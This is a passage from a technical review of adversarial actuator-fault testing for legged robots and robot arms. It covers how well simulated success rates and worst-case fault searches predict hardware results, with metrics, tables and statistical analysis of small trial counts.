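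The extra reward r_t guides the adversary before it has caused any falls. r_t grows when the body tilts or shakes and when a joint's torque exceeds its limit. Shi and colleagues also tried rewarding the adversary with the negative of the controller's own reward. That adversary made the robot follow its speed command badly and use more torque, but never made it fall. If a robot's reward consists mostly of performance terms like speed tracking and torque use, a search for actuator faults that minimise that reward could also miss falls.

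In simulation, no attack through a single channel toppled the robot, but attacks through any two channels together did. For the hardware test, Shi and colleagues used only the false orientation and the altered commands, because they could not accurately reproduce the forces on a real robot. With orientation errors of up to 3°, ANYmal lost its balance on flat ground both in simulation and in reality, and a safety stop ended the real run before the robot hit the floor. With the errors scaled down to 2°, it stayed upright in both. The simulated and real results matched at both strengths, which is good evidence that the weakness found in simulation was real. But Shi and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each attack, so they may have seen each outcome only once.

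The researchers then trained the controller further in simulation, with a 5% chance of using the adversary in place of random disturbances. New adversaries, now allowed errors of up to 5°, could not topple the improved controller in simulation or on the robot, even while an operator added other disturbances. The robot also kept its footing better on a wet whiteboard and a mattress. In simulated tests on four kinds of terrain, the average speed error changed by no more than 0.008 m/s, so the added robustness barely affected normal walking.

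In simulation, such weaknesses were hard to find without a search. For a simpler controller without vision, Shi and colleagues allowed pushes of up to 100 newtons on each horizontal axis. Four standard tests with constant, changing or brief pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary succeeded every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to try to topple the robot, using joysticks to push it and alter its commands. Three succeeded, in 4.0 to 11.5 seconds on average, while a comparable adversary took 1.38 seconds.

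In another simulated experiment, the researchers limited the adversary to pushes directed at least partly toward one side and trained the controller to resist them. A new adversary without that restriction toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing it toward the other side.

Shi and colleagues did not test weakened, locked or otherwise faulty actuators, in simulation or on hardware. Their closest test was a simulated attack that drove a healthy knee motor beyond its torque limit, which does not show how the controller would perform with a motor that had already lost torque.

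### Weakened and locked joints on quadrupeds

The A1 experiments of 2023 did involve weakened joints. *Adaptive Control Strategy for Quadruped Robots in Actuator Degradation Scenarios* compared three controllers, all trained in simulation on faults in one joint at a time:

- one controller trained by reinforcement learning on faults in all 12 joints
- a simple network that imitates 12 specialists, each trained on faults in a different joint
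- ADAPT, which imitates the same specialists with a transformer, a network that also takes in the recent history of states and commands

On the physical robot, all three controllers handled mild weakening, but only ADAPT kept walking when a joint lost at least 90% of its torque. With the left front calf at 90% loss, the first controller kept its normal gait and fell. The second changed its gait only after the body had tipped too far. ADAPT moved the robot's weight away from the weak leg and walked on. Without trial counts, these results are demonstrations, not measured success rates. It is also unclear whether ADAPT had to detect the fault itself, since its input in training included the true degradation rate.

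The worst-case searches on Ant allowed a loss of at most 50%, and in that range one weak joint caused the A1 little trouble. Position control may be part of the reason, since the joint's gap from its target only has to double to make up for a 50% loss but has to grow tenfold for a 90% loss. All three controllers had also been trained with weak joints. These trials therefore do not show how a controller without such training would handle mild losses in several joints at once, a kind of fault that a worst-case search can find.

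*FT-WBC* (June 2026) gives proper trial counts for a Unitree Go2 quadruped with an arm on its back. The robot has to pick up an object from the ground and place it on a table. Its controller estimates which leg joint is faulty and limits how far the body leans towards that leg. The controller was trained only on weakened joints, so locked joints were a new kind of fault. Each entry in the results table gives the number of trials out of 20 in which the robot stayed upright, then the number in which it also placed the object.

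| Table height | 10% of normal torque | No torque | Locked joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20 / 19 | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 |
| 75 cm | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 | 17 / 14 |
| 90 cm | 19 / 16 | 16 / 13 | 14 / 9 |

Over all 180 trials, the robot stayed upright in 164 and completed the task in 139. That is a strong result for a controller with no training on hardware, though rates based on 20 trials are imprecise. With a locked joint at 90 cm, for example, the robot stayed upright in 14 of 20 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. *FT-WBC* attributes the low completion rate in that condition to the controller being conservative about tilting the body. But the robot fell in six of the 11 failed trials and stayed upright without placing the object in only five.

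The hardware trials did not include a healthy robot or a rival controller for comparison. The 90 cm table requires an extreme tilt, so a healthy robot might also have failed some of those trials. *FT-WBC* did compare controllers in simulation, where its own kept the robot upright in 80.8% of trials with a dead joint, compared with 29.4% for a controller without fault tolerance.

The physical robot stayed upright in 55 of 60 trials with a dead joint and 50 of 60 with a locked one. In simulation, locked joints caused fewer falls than dead ones, and 91.1% of trials with a locked joint ended without a fall. The choice of joint may explain the reversal. In the hardware trials that *FT-WBC* describes individually, the dead joint was a thigh and the locked one a calf, and calf faults were the hardest in simulation. The tasks also differed, and the difference between the two faults on hardware could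 be chance.

### Humanoids without added faults

Two recent humanoid projects perturbed the actuators in training but not in the hardware tests. In one, Zhang and colleagues used a simulated Unitree G1 and alternated between training a controller and training a selective adversary that altered the robot's sensor readings and commands. They then compared this controller on the physical robot with one trained under domain randomization, running five groups of ten trials per controller on each terrain.

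| Terrain | Success with domain randomization | Success with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The average rises from 65% to 90%, which Zhang and colleagues report as a relative gain of about 40%. In a second test, the robot had to perform a 120-second dance. The controller trained under domain randomization lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the adversarially trained one finished with a 32% smaller tracking error. These trials show that adversarial training can help on difficult ground, but they provide no evidence about weak motors.

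Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, trained a torque controller for TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg. They simulated thousands of robots in parallel and perturbed only half of them, which proved necessary for learning a proper gait. For each perturbed robot, the program adds an error to every torque command:

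τ_executed = τ_commanded + σ tanh(N(s))

N is a neural network that receives the robot's state s, and σ is the largest possible error, 50 Nm for a joint. The program gives N new random weights at the start of each episode instead of searching for harmful errors. Because the error depends on the state, it can resemble friction in one episode and a spring in another, which a fixed factor 1 + δ cannot do. N outputs zero when its input is zero, on the assumption that a motionless, unloaded robot has no torque error, so it cannot represent a constant bias.

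Cha and colleagues compared this method with ordinary domain randomization and with a method that adds random offsets and noise to the torques. The physical robot had to walk forward at 0.4 m/s over a slightly uneven, slippery laboratory floor. It walked with every controller trained with the new method, with two of the three trained with domain randomization, and with none of those trained with random offsets and noise. Few controllers were tested per method, and the new method's advantage over domain randomization was a difference of one controller.

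Training with random offsets and noise failed on the robot, although it had done better than domain randomization in an earlier simulated test. That test added an unfamiliar spring to every joint. All the controllers trained with random offsets and noise walked with the spring, as did all those trained with the new method, while all those trained with domain randomization fell. A tester who relied on this simulated actuator fault would have ranked random offsets and noise above domain randomization, but domain randomization did better on the robot.

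### Which worst-case faults reached a robot

| Robot | Worst-case search in simulation | Test on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| D'Claw hand | Greedy search over broken joints | Every pair of broken joints |
| ANYmal quadruped | Learned attack on orientation, commands and outside forces | The same kind of attack without the forces |
| A1 quadruped | None | One weakened joint at a time |
| Go2 quadruped with arm | None | One weakened, dead or locked joint at a time |
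| G1 humanoid | Learned attack on sensor readings and commands | Rough terrain and a dance, with no added fault |
| TOCABI humanoid | None | Walking, with no added fault |

Only the D'Claw experiment both searched for harmful actuator faults and tested the same kind of fault on hardware. If the search, like the tests, considered faults in at most two joints, any pair it found must be among the 36 that Yang and colleagues tried. They do not identify that pair or report whether it was also the most harmful on the physical hand. The ANYmal experiment transferred a particular attack from simulation to the robot, but the motors were healthy. None of the six projects searched for the worst graded fault, with a separate factor 1 + δ_i for each joint, and then applied it to a physical robot.

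## How well does a simulated result predict a physical one?

A tester can use a simulation to predict how often a physical robot will succeed under a given fault, which of several controllers will perform best, or which of several faults will do the most harm. A simulation can be accurate for one of these predictions and badly wrong for another, so the accuracy of each needs to be measured separately.

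### Measures of agreement

Suppose that four controllers run under the same fault on a physical robot and in two simulators, with these invented success rates in percent:

| Controller | Physical robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 90 | 42 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 46 |
| C | 25 | 70 | 22 |
| D | 10 | 60 | 15 |

Simulator 1 is far too optimistic but ranks the controllers correctly. Simulator 2 comes close to every rate but swaps A and B.

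*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates surgical robot policies, measures the error in success rates with the mean bias error:

MBE = (1/N) Σ_i (S_i − R_i)

where S_i is the simulated success rate of controller i, R_i the real one, and N the number of pairs. Simulator 1 has a bias of 44 points. Simulator 2 has a bias of zero, because its errors cancel. The mean absolute error, which ignores the signs, is 5.5 points for Simulator 2 and still 44 for Simulator 1.

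Correlation measures whether the simulated and real rates rise together. Pearson's r is 1 when the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line and near 0 when they show no linear trend. Spearman's ρ uses only the ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_i d_i² / (N(N² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between a controller's simulated and real rank. Simulator 1 has r above 0.99 and ρ = 1, and Simulator 2 has r = 0.93 and ρ = 0.8.

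Spearman's ρ treats a swap between two nearly equal controllers like a swap between a good one and a useless one. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · [the simulator orders i and j wrongly]

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Simulator 1 has an MMRV of 0. Simulator 2 swaps A and B, so each has a maximum rank violation of 10 points, and the MMRV is 0.05.

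The same formulas measure how well a simulator ranks faults if i stands for a fault instead of a controller. A simulator can rank controllers correctly and still rank faults incorrectly. Suppose controller A succeeds on the physical robot in 70% of trials with a weak hip and 30% with a weak knee, and controller B succeeds in 50% and 20%. A simulator that gives 60% and 80% for A, and 40% and 65% for B, correctly ranks A above B under both faults. But its success rates are lower for the hip fault than for the knee fault, so a search for the worst fault would return the hip instead of the knee.

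A single correlation over all controllers and faults can hide errors in how the simulator ranks the controllers. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates r and ρ over 16 combinations of method and task, and also reports rank violations within each task. The within-task measure is necessary because some tasks may be hard for every method, both in simulation and in reality, which raises the overall correlation even if the simulator ranks the methods wrongly. Faults severe enough to impair every controller could have the same effect.

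### Comparisons on healthy robots

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested nine navigation controllers on a small wheeled robot and in a simulated copy of the same room, with 45 runs per controller in each. Nearly all the controllers succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. On a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of controllers ranked differently in simulation than in reality.

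Kadian and colleagues identified a simulator error as the main cause of the mismatch between simulated and physical results. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the controllers had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The physical robot stopped when it touched a wall. With sliding switched off, the correlation for success rose to 0.84 and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell to five. This setting was chosen from 22 combinations because it gave the highest correlation for the same nine controllers, so the agreement might be somewhat weaker for new controllers. The improvement is unlikely to be entirely luck, though, because the sliding error has a physical explanation.

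In 2024, Li and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for robot arms with SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real test scenes. For six policies on three groups of tasks, r averaged 0.92 and MMRV 0.056. When they varied the scene for a single policy, moving the camera or changing the table's texture did much more harm than changing the lighting, both in simulation and in reality. New patterned table textures lowered the success rate by 24 points in simulation and 25 on the robot, while new plain colours lowered it by 2 and 4 points.

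One experiment tested whether a weakness found in simulation would also appear on a real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one colouring of the arm and in none with another, while the policy RT-1-X was less sensitive to the change. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two. A tester could likewise find a harmful actuator fault in simulation and then apply it to the real robot.

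More recent comparisons often use learned simulators, which predict the camera images that follow each action. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports r = 0.989 and ρ = 0.970 between its simulated results and a real-world leaderboard for eight policies, and the correlation rose with the number of trials. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) ranked eight policy variants accurately, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. *WorldComposer* (2026), which builds simulated scenes resembling real ones, reports r = 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated and real scores were strongly correlated on four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly higher.

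These coefficients depend on which policies the researchers compare. Li and colleagues point out that small differences can change r drastically when all policies perform about equally well. Their six policies included one from the very start of training, which makes a high r easier to reach. Some checks are also very small. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) calls paired tests very difficult to carry out accurately and reports one, which covered a single task and three policies. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and in reality, and the third failed in both.

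### Ranking perturbations by harm

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) measured both rankings, with five vision-language-action models in three simulators and on a real arm. It used 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The perturbations changed the lighting and image quality, the layout of the scene, the wording of the instruction, or the object to handle. For each model, the study scored the harm done by perturbation d as

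I_d = (S_best − S_d) / (S_best − S_worst)

where S_d is the success rate under d, and S_best and S_worst are the model's highest and lowest rates over all the perturbations. The most harmful perturbation scores 1 and the mildest 0. The last four columns of the table give the average score over the five models.

| | Ranking of models, ρ | MMRV | Vision | Layout | Wording | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
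| Real arm | | | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.060 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

VLA-Arena ranked the five models in the same order as on the real arm when the wording changed. But layout changes did the most harm in VLA-Arena, while new objects did the most harm on the real arm, so a worst-case search in VLA-Arena would have identified the wrong perturbation. REALM ranked all four perturbations correctly. A small amount of extra training in REALM before the test raised its ρ for the models from 0.70 to 0.875.

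The study concludes that simulators that rank models well also rank perturbations well, but it bases this on only three simulators. Each model had five real trials per task under each perturbation, so across nine tasks each real success rate comes from about 45 trials, and some of the disagreement about closely matched models may be due to chance. SIMPLER's average r was 0.40 here, compared with 0.92 in the original work, which used different models, tasks and perturbations. A high correlation on one set of tests evidently does not guarantee a high correlation on another.

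None of the coefficients above comes from a robot with an actuator fault. The closest evidence is still the match between simulation and hardware that Yang and colleagues reported for their hardened D'Claw controller, but they did not calculate a correlation.

### Why the worst case may transfer less well

A search for the most harmful fault tends to select faults whose harm the simulator exaggerates. Suppose the real loss in success rate averages 25 percentage points across faults, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that the simulator adds an error to each loss, and that these errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The average simulated loss over a large random set of faults is then 25 points, the same as the real average.

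Suppose a search picks the fault with the largest simulated loss out of 1,000. If the losses and the simulator's errors are normally distributed and independent, the simulated loss for that fault will be about 71 points. About half of its excess over the mean comes from the simulator's error, so the expected loss on the physical robot is 48 points. The truly worst of the 1,000 faults would cause a physical loss of about 57 points, but the search has probably missed it. If the simulator's errors had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 10, the simulated loss would be 61 points and the expected physical loss would be 54.

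The simulator makes the same error every time it runs the same fault, so fresh simulated episodes don't remove this bias as they do the bias caused by noisy scores. Only a test on hardware will expose the error. In this example, the selected fault is still nearly twice as harmful as the average one, so the search remains useful for choosing which faults to try on the robot.

The wall-sliding controllers show that an optimiser can find such errors unaided. A fault search could do the same on a walking robot. If the simulated floor were too slippery, for example, the search would favour faults that make the feet push sideways. Adversarial training in that simulator would then teach the robot to avoid a kind of fall that seldom happens in reality.

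Severe faults also take the robot into conditions that simulators represent poorly. A stumbling robot hits the ground with its knees and the edges of its feet, and Cha and colleagues cite earlier work in which errors in the contact model significantly degraded walking. The remaining motors may reach their torque limits, so an error in the assumed limit can change whether the robot recovers. They also heat up more, because the heat produced in a motor's windings grows with the square of its torque. A healthy motor supplying 1.4 times its usual torque produces about twice as much heat. The standard MuJoCo robot models don't include motor temperature, so in simulation a healthy motor can compensate for a weak one indefinitely.

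Some tests are less sensitive to errors in the simulated physics. Li and colleagues varied the mass of a drinks can, the friction of the gripper and the friction of a cabinet's joints over plausible ranges. Success rates moved by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well. However, lifting a can leaves more room for error than recovering from a stumble, and none of these changes affected the arm's motors.

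### Measured actuator models

According to Cha and colleagues, policies fail to transfer from simulation to legged robots mainly because of actuator dynamics and communication delays. Their humanoid, TOCABI, has a gear ratio of 100, which makes it harder to infer joint torque from the motor's behavior. The robot also controls motor current rather than torque, so the torque depends on a conversion factor that is not known exactly. In training, they varied this factor by up to 20% either way and added delays of up to 10 milliseconds. Even without a fault, the robot's torque error could therefore be not much smaller than the ε = 0.3 used in the fault searches.

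Engineers can reduce this uncertainty by measurement. System identification adjusts the parameters of a simulated robot until it moves like the real one under the same commands. Li and colleagues did this for the stiffness and damping of an arm's joints, using recorded movements. They then repeated their can-lifting test with two sets of deliberately wrong values:

| Joint parameters | Error in the arm's path | MMRV |
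|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the real arm | 0.131 | 0.031 |
| Wrong, set 1 | 0.267 | 0.070 |
| Wrong, set 2 | 0.432 | 0.100 |

The simulator ranked the policies less accurately when the simulated arm followed the real one less closely. An actuator fault could create the same mismatch by changing the real arm. If an engineer fits the simulator to a healthy arm and the arm's joints later loosen, the fitted values are wrong for the worn arm.

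Another approach trains a neural network on hardware data to correct the simulated torques. Cha and colleagues note that this takes a lot of data and may need torque sensors on the output side of the joints or a controller that already partly works. For industrial-style arms, Lee and colleagues cite models of joint friction and other dynamics that researchers have tested on the Franka Panda and the UR5e. To predict the effect of a fault, such a model would need measurements from a faulty actuator or would have to extrapolate from a healthy one.

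Adding a model of actuator errors based on measurements does not always improve a simulator's predictions. Kadian and colleagues used a model of their robot's movement errors based on motion-capture measurements of the same type of robot. Their simulator predicted the real results best with these errors switched off, and they suspect the model did not match the conditions in their room.

### The two arms of the RoboStress study

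Lee and colleagues ran three versions of each policy in the RoboStress scenarios and on two Piper arms, one new and one older. The results provide a rough test of whether performance under simulated faults predicts which training method works best on hardware. All figures are success rates in percent, and each hardware figure comes from 100 episodes, 25 for each of four tasks.

| Policy and robot | Base policy | Adversarial training | Online updates |
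|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, new arm | 43 | 52 | 76 |
| π0.5, older arm | 43 | 50 | 74 |
| π0.5, simulated average | 49.1 | 49.8 | 56.6 |
| π0, new arm | 40 | 47 | 72 |
| π0, older arm | 38 | 49 | 71 |
| π0, simulated average | 41.7 | 38.8 | 44.2 |

Online updates produced the largest gains for both policies in simulation and on the real arms, but their advantage was much smaller in simulation. They gained 31 to 33 points on the real arms, compared with 7.5 points for π0.5 and 2.5 for π0 in simulation. Adversarial training gained 7 to 11 points on the arms. In simulation it gained 0.7 points for π0.5 but lost 2.9 for π0, so the simulated results wrongly ranked the adversarially trained π0 below the base policy.

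Sampling error is large in each single comparison. The rise from 43% to 52%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to +23 points. Across both policies and both arms, the base policies succeeded in 164 of 400 episodes and the adversarially trained ones in 198 of 400. This gain of 8.5 points has an interval of about 2 to 15, so the method probably helped on these arms. Of the 16 comparisons on individual tasks, 12 favoured adversarial training, three favoured the base policy and one was a tie. The simulated averages come from 16,800 episodes each, so sampling error in the simulation explains little of the disagreement.

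Other differences between the simulated and physical tests could explain it. The real arms have one joint fewer than the simulated arm. Their policies commanded joint positions 30 times a second, while the simulated arm's policies commanded hand movements 20 times a second. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned the policies separately for each real arm, on 30 demonstrations per task, so the networks that ran on the real arms were not the ones used in simulation.

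The fine-tuning may also have hidden the effect of wear. During the demonstrations, an operator steered the arm and the program recorded the commanded joint positions. An operator who sees the arm fall short will push the command a little further, so the recordings from the older arm probably contain some compensation for its faults. This could be one reason the base policies did about as well on the older arm as on the new one.

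The real arms had an unknown mixture of faults, so it is also unclear which simulated result to compare with theirs. In simulation, the effect of adversarial training on π0.5 ranged from a loss of 5.2 points under a heavy payload to a gain of 7.0 points with an aged transmission. The base policies succeeded in at most 43% of real episodes but in more than 90% of simulated ones without faults, so many of the real failures may have been unrelated to actuators. Adversarial training may have helped with those failures instead, for example by making the policies less dependent on the details of a small set of demonstrations.

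### How little ten trials settle

Many hardware tests use ten trials per condition. A Wilson interval shows which true success rates are compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n the number of trials, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an observed rate of 80%, the intervals are:

| Trials | Successes | 95% interval |
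|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for a success rate takes about four times as many trials. Small numbers of trials also make rankings uncertain. If one controller succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, and each gets ten physical trials, the worse controller will do at least as well as the better one in about 22% of comparisons. In those cases, even a perfect simulator would appear to have ranked the controllers incorrectly.

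### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Since real trials are expensive, researchers have looked for ways to supplement them with simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few measurements with many predictions. The tester draws n + N starting conditions at random. The robot and the simulator both run n of them, and the simulator alone runs the other N. The estimate of the real success rate is

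R̂ = (mean simulated result over the N conditions) + (mean of real minus simulated result over the n pairs)

The second term corrects the simulator's bias, so the estimate is right on average. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same two-stage method to fine manipulation.

Suppose a robot with a weak knee succeeds in 30 of 50 real trials. In simulation, it succeeds in 39 of the same 50 trials, including 29 that also succeeded in reality, and in 80% of 1,000 further trials. The simulator overestimates success in the 50 paired trials by 78 − 60 = 18 points, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is 80 − 18 = 62%. This estimate has a standard error of 6.3 points, compared with 6.9 for the 50 real trials alone. Matching that precision without the simulator would take about 61 real trials.

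The gain is modest because the simulator was only fairly good at predicting which individual trials would fail. If its successes and failures had been unrelated to the real ones, the standard error would have risen to 9.2 points, and the tester would have gotten a more precise estimate without the simulator. Giving the simulated results a smaller weight in both terms avoids this. With the best weight for this example, about 0.65, the standard error is 5.8 points, about what 70 real trials alone would give.

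Simulated results can serve as control variates, which are correlated quantities used to reduce the noise in an estimate. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi et al., 2026) applies this idea to training, using simulated data to reduce the noise in what a policy learns without changing the target it learns towards. On MuJoCo tasks, this worked better than simply mixing simulated and real experience.

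Pairing simulated and physical trials is fairly easy when the fault is applied in software, because the tester can use the same δ and nearly the same starting posture in both. The method estimates the success rate under a fault that the tester has already chosen, but it does not correct the search that chose that fault.

### A study that would answer the question

Researchers would have to run the same random and worst-case faults in simulation and on hardware to find out whether worst-case results transfer less well than average ones. One possible experiment uses a quadruped with 12 joints and four controllers: an ordinary one, one trained with domain randomization, one trained on random faults and one trained on worst-case faults. A fault weakens up to three joints by up to 90% each. A trial succeeds if the robot walks a set distance without falling.

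Every controller would face the same 24 faults. Twelve would be random, and the other twelve would come from worst-case searches, three for each controller. Each new search would exclude faults close to those already found. With 40 trials per fault and 40 without a fault, each controller would need 1,000 trials on the robot. At three minutes per trial, the 4,000 trials for all four controllers would take 200 hours, or 25 working days. The study of five vision-language-action models used between a quarter and a third as many real trials.

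For success rates near 50%, the smallest difference that a comparison with n trials on each side detects with 80% probability is about 2.8 √(0.5/n):

| Comparison | Trials on each side | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers, over all random faults | 480 | 9 points |
| Two faults, over all controllers | 160 | 16 points |
| Two faults, one controller | 40 | 31 points |

The study could therefore rank the controllers fairly well but could not distinguish between faults that were similarly harmful. MMRV would be a better measure than ρ for the faults, because it hardly changes when two faults of nearly equal harm swap ranks.

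The main result would be the simulator's error, S − R, for random faults and for each controller's own worst-case faults. If that error varies between faults with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier example, the study would measure the difference in average error between the two kinds of fault to within about 9 points. Cutting the trials per fault from 40 to ten would widen that margin only to 13 points, because much of the uncertainty comes from the small number of faults. A pilot with 1,000 trials could therefore detect an exaggeration as large as the 23 points in that example, although it would provide little information about any single fault.

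The researchers would have to finalize the simulated predictions before the first hardware trial and tune the simulator only on data from the healthy robot. Otherwise they would be measuring how well they can fit the simulator to known results. They should also run the conditions in random order and let the motors cool between trials, or a fault tested late in the day could look worse because the robot was hot.
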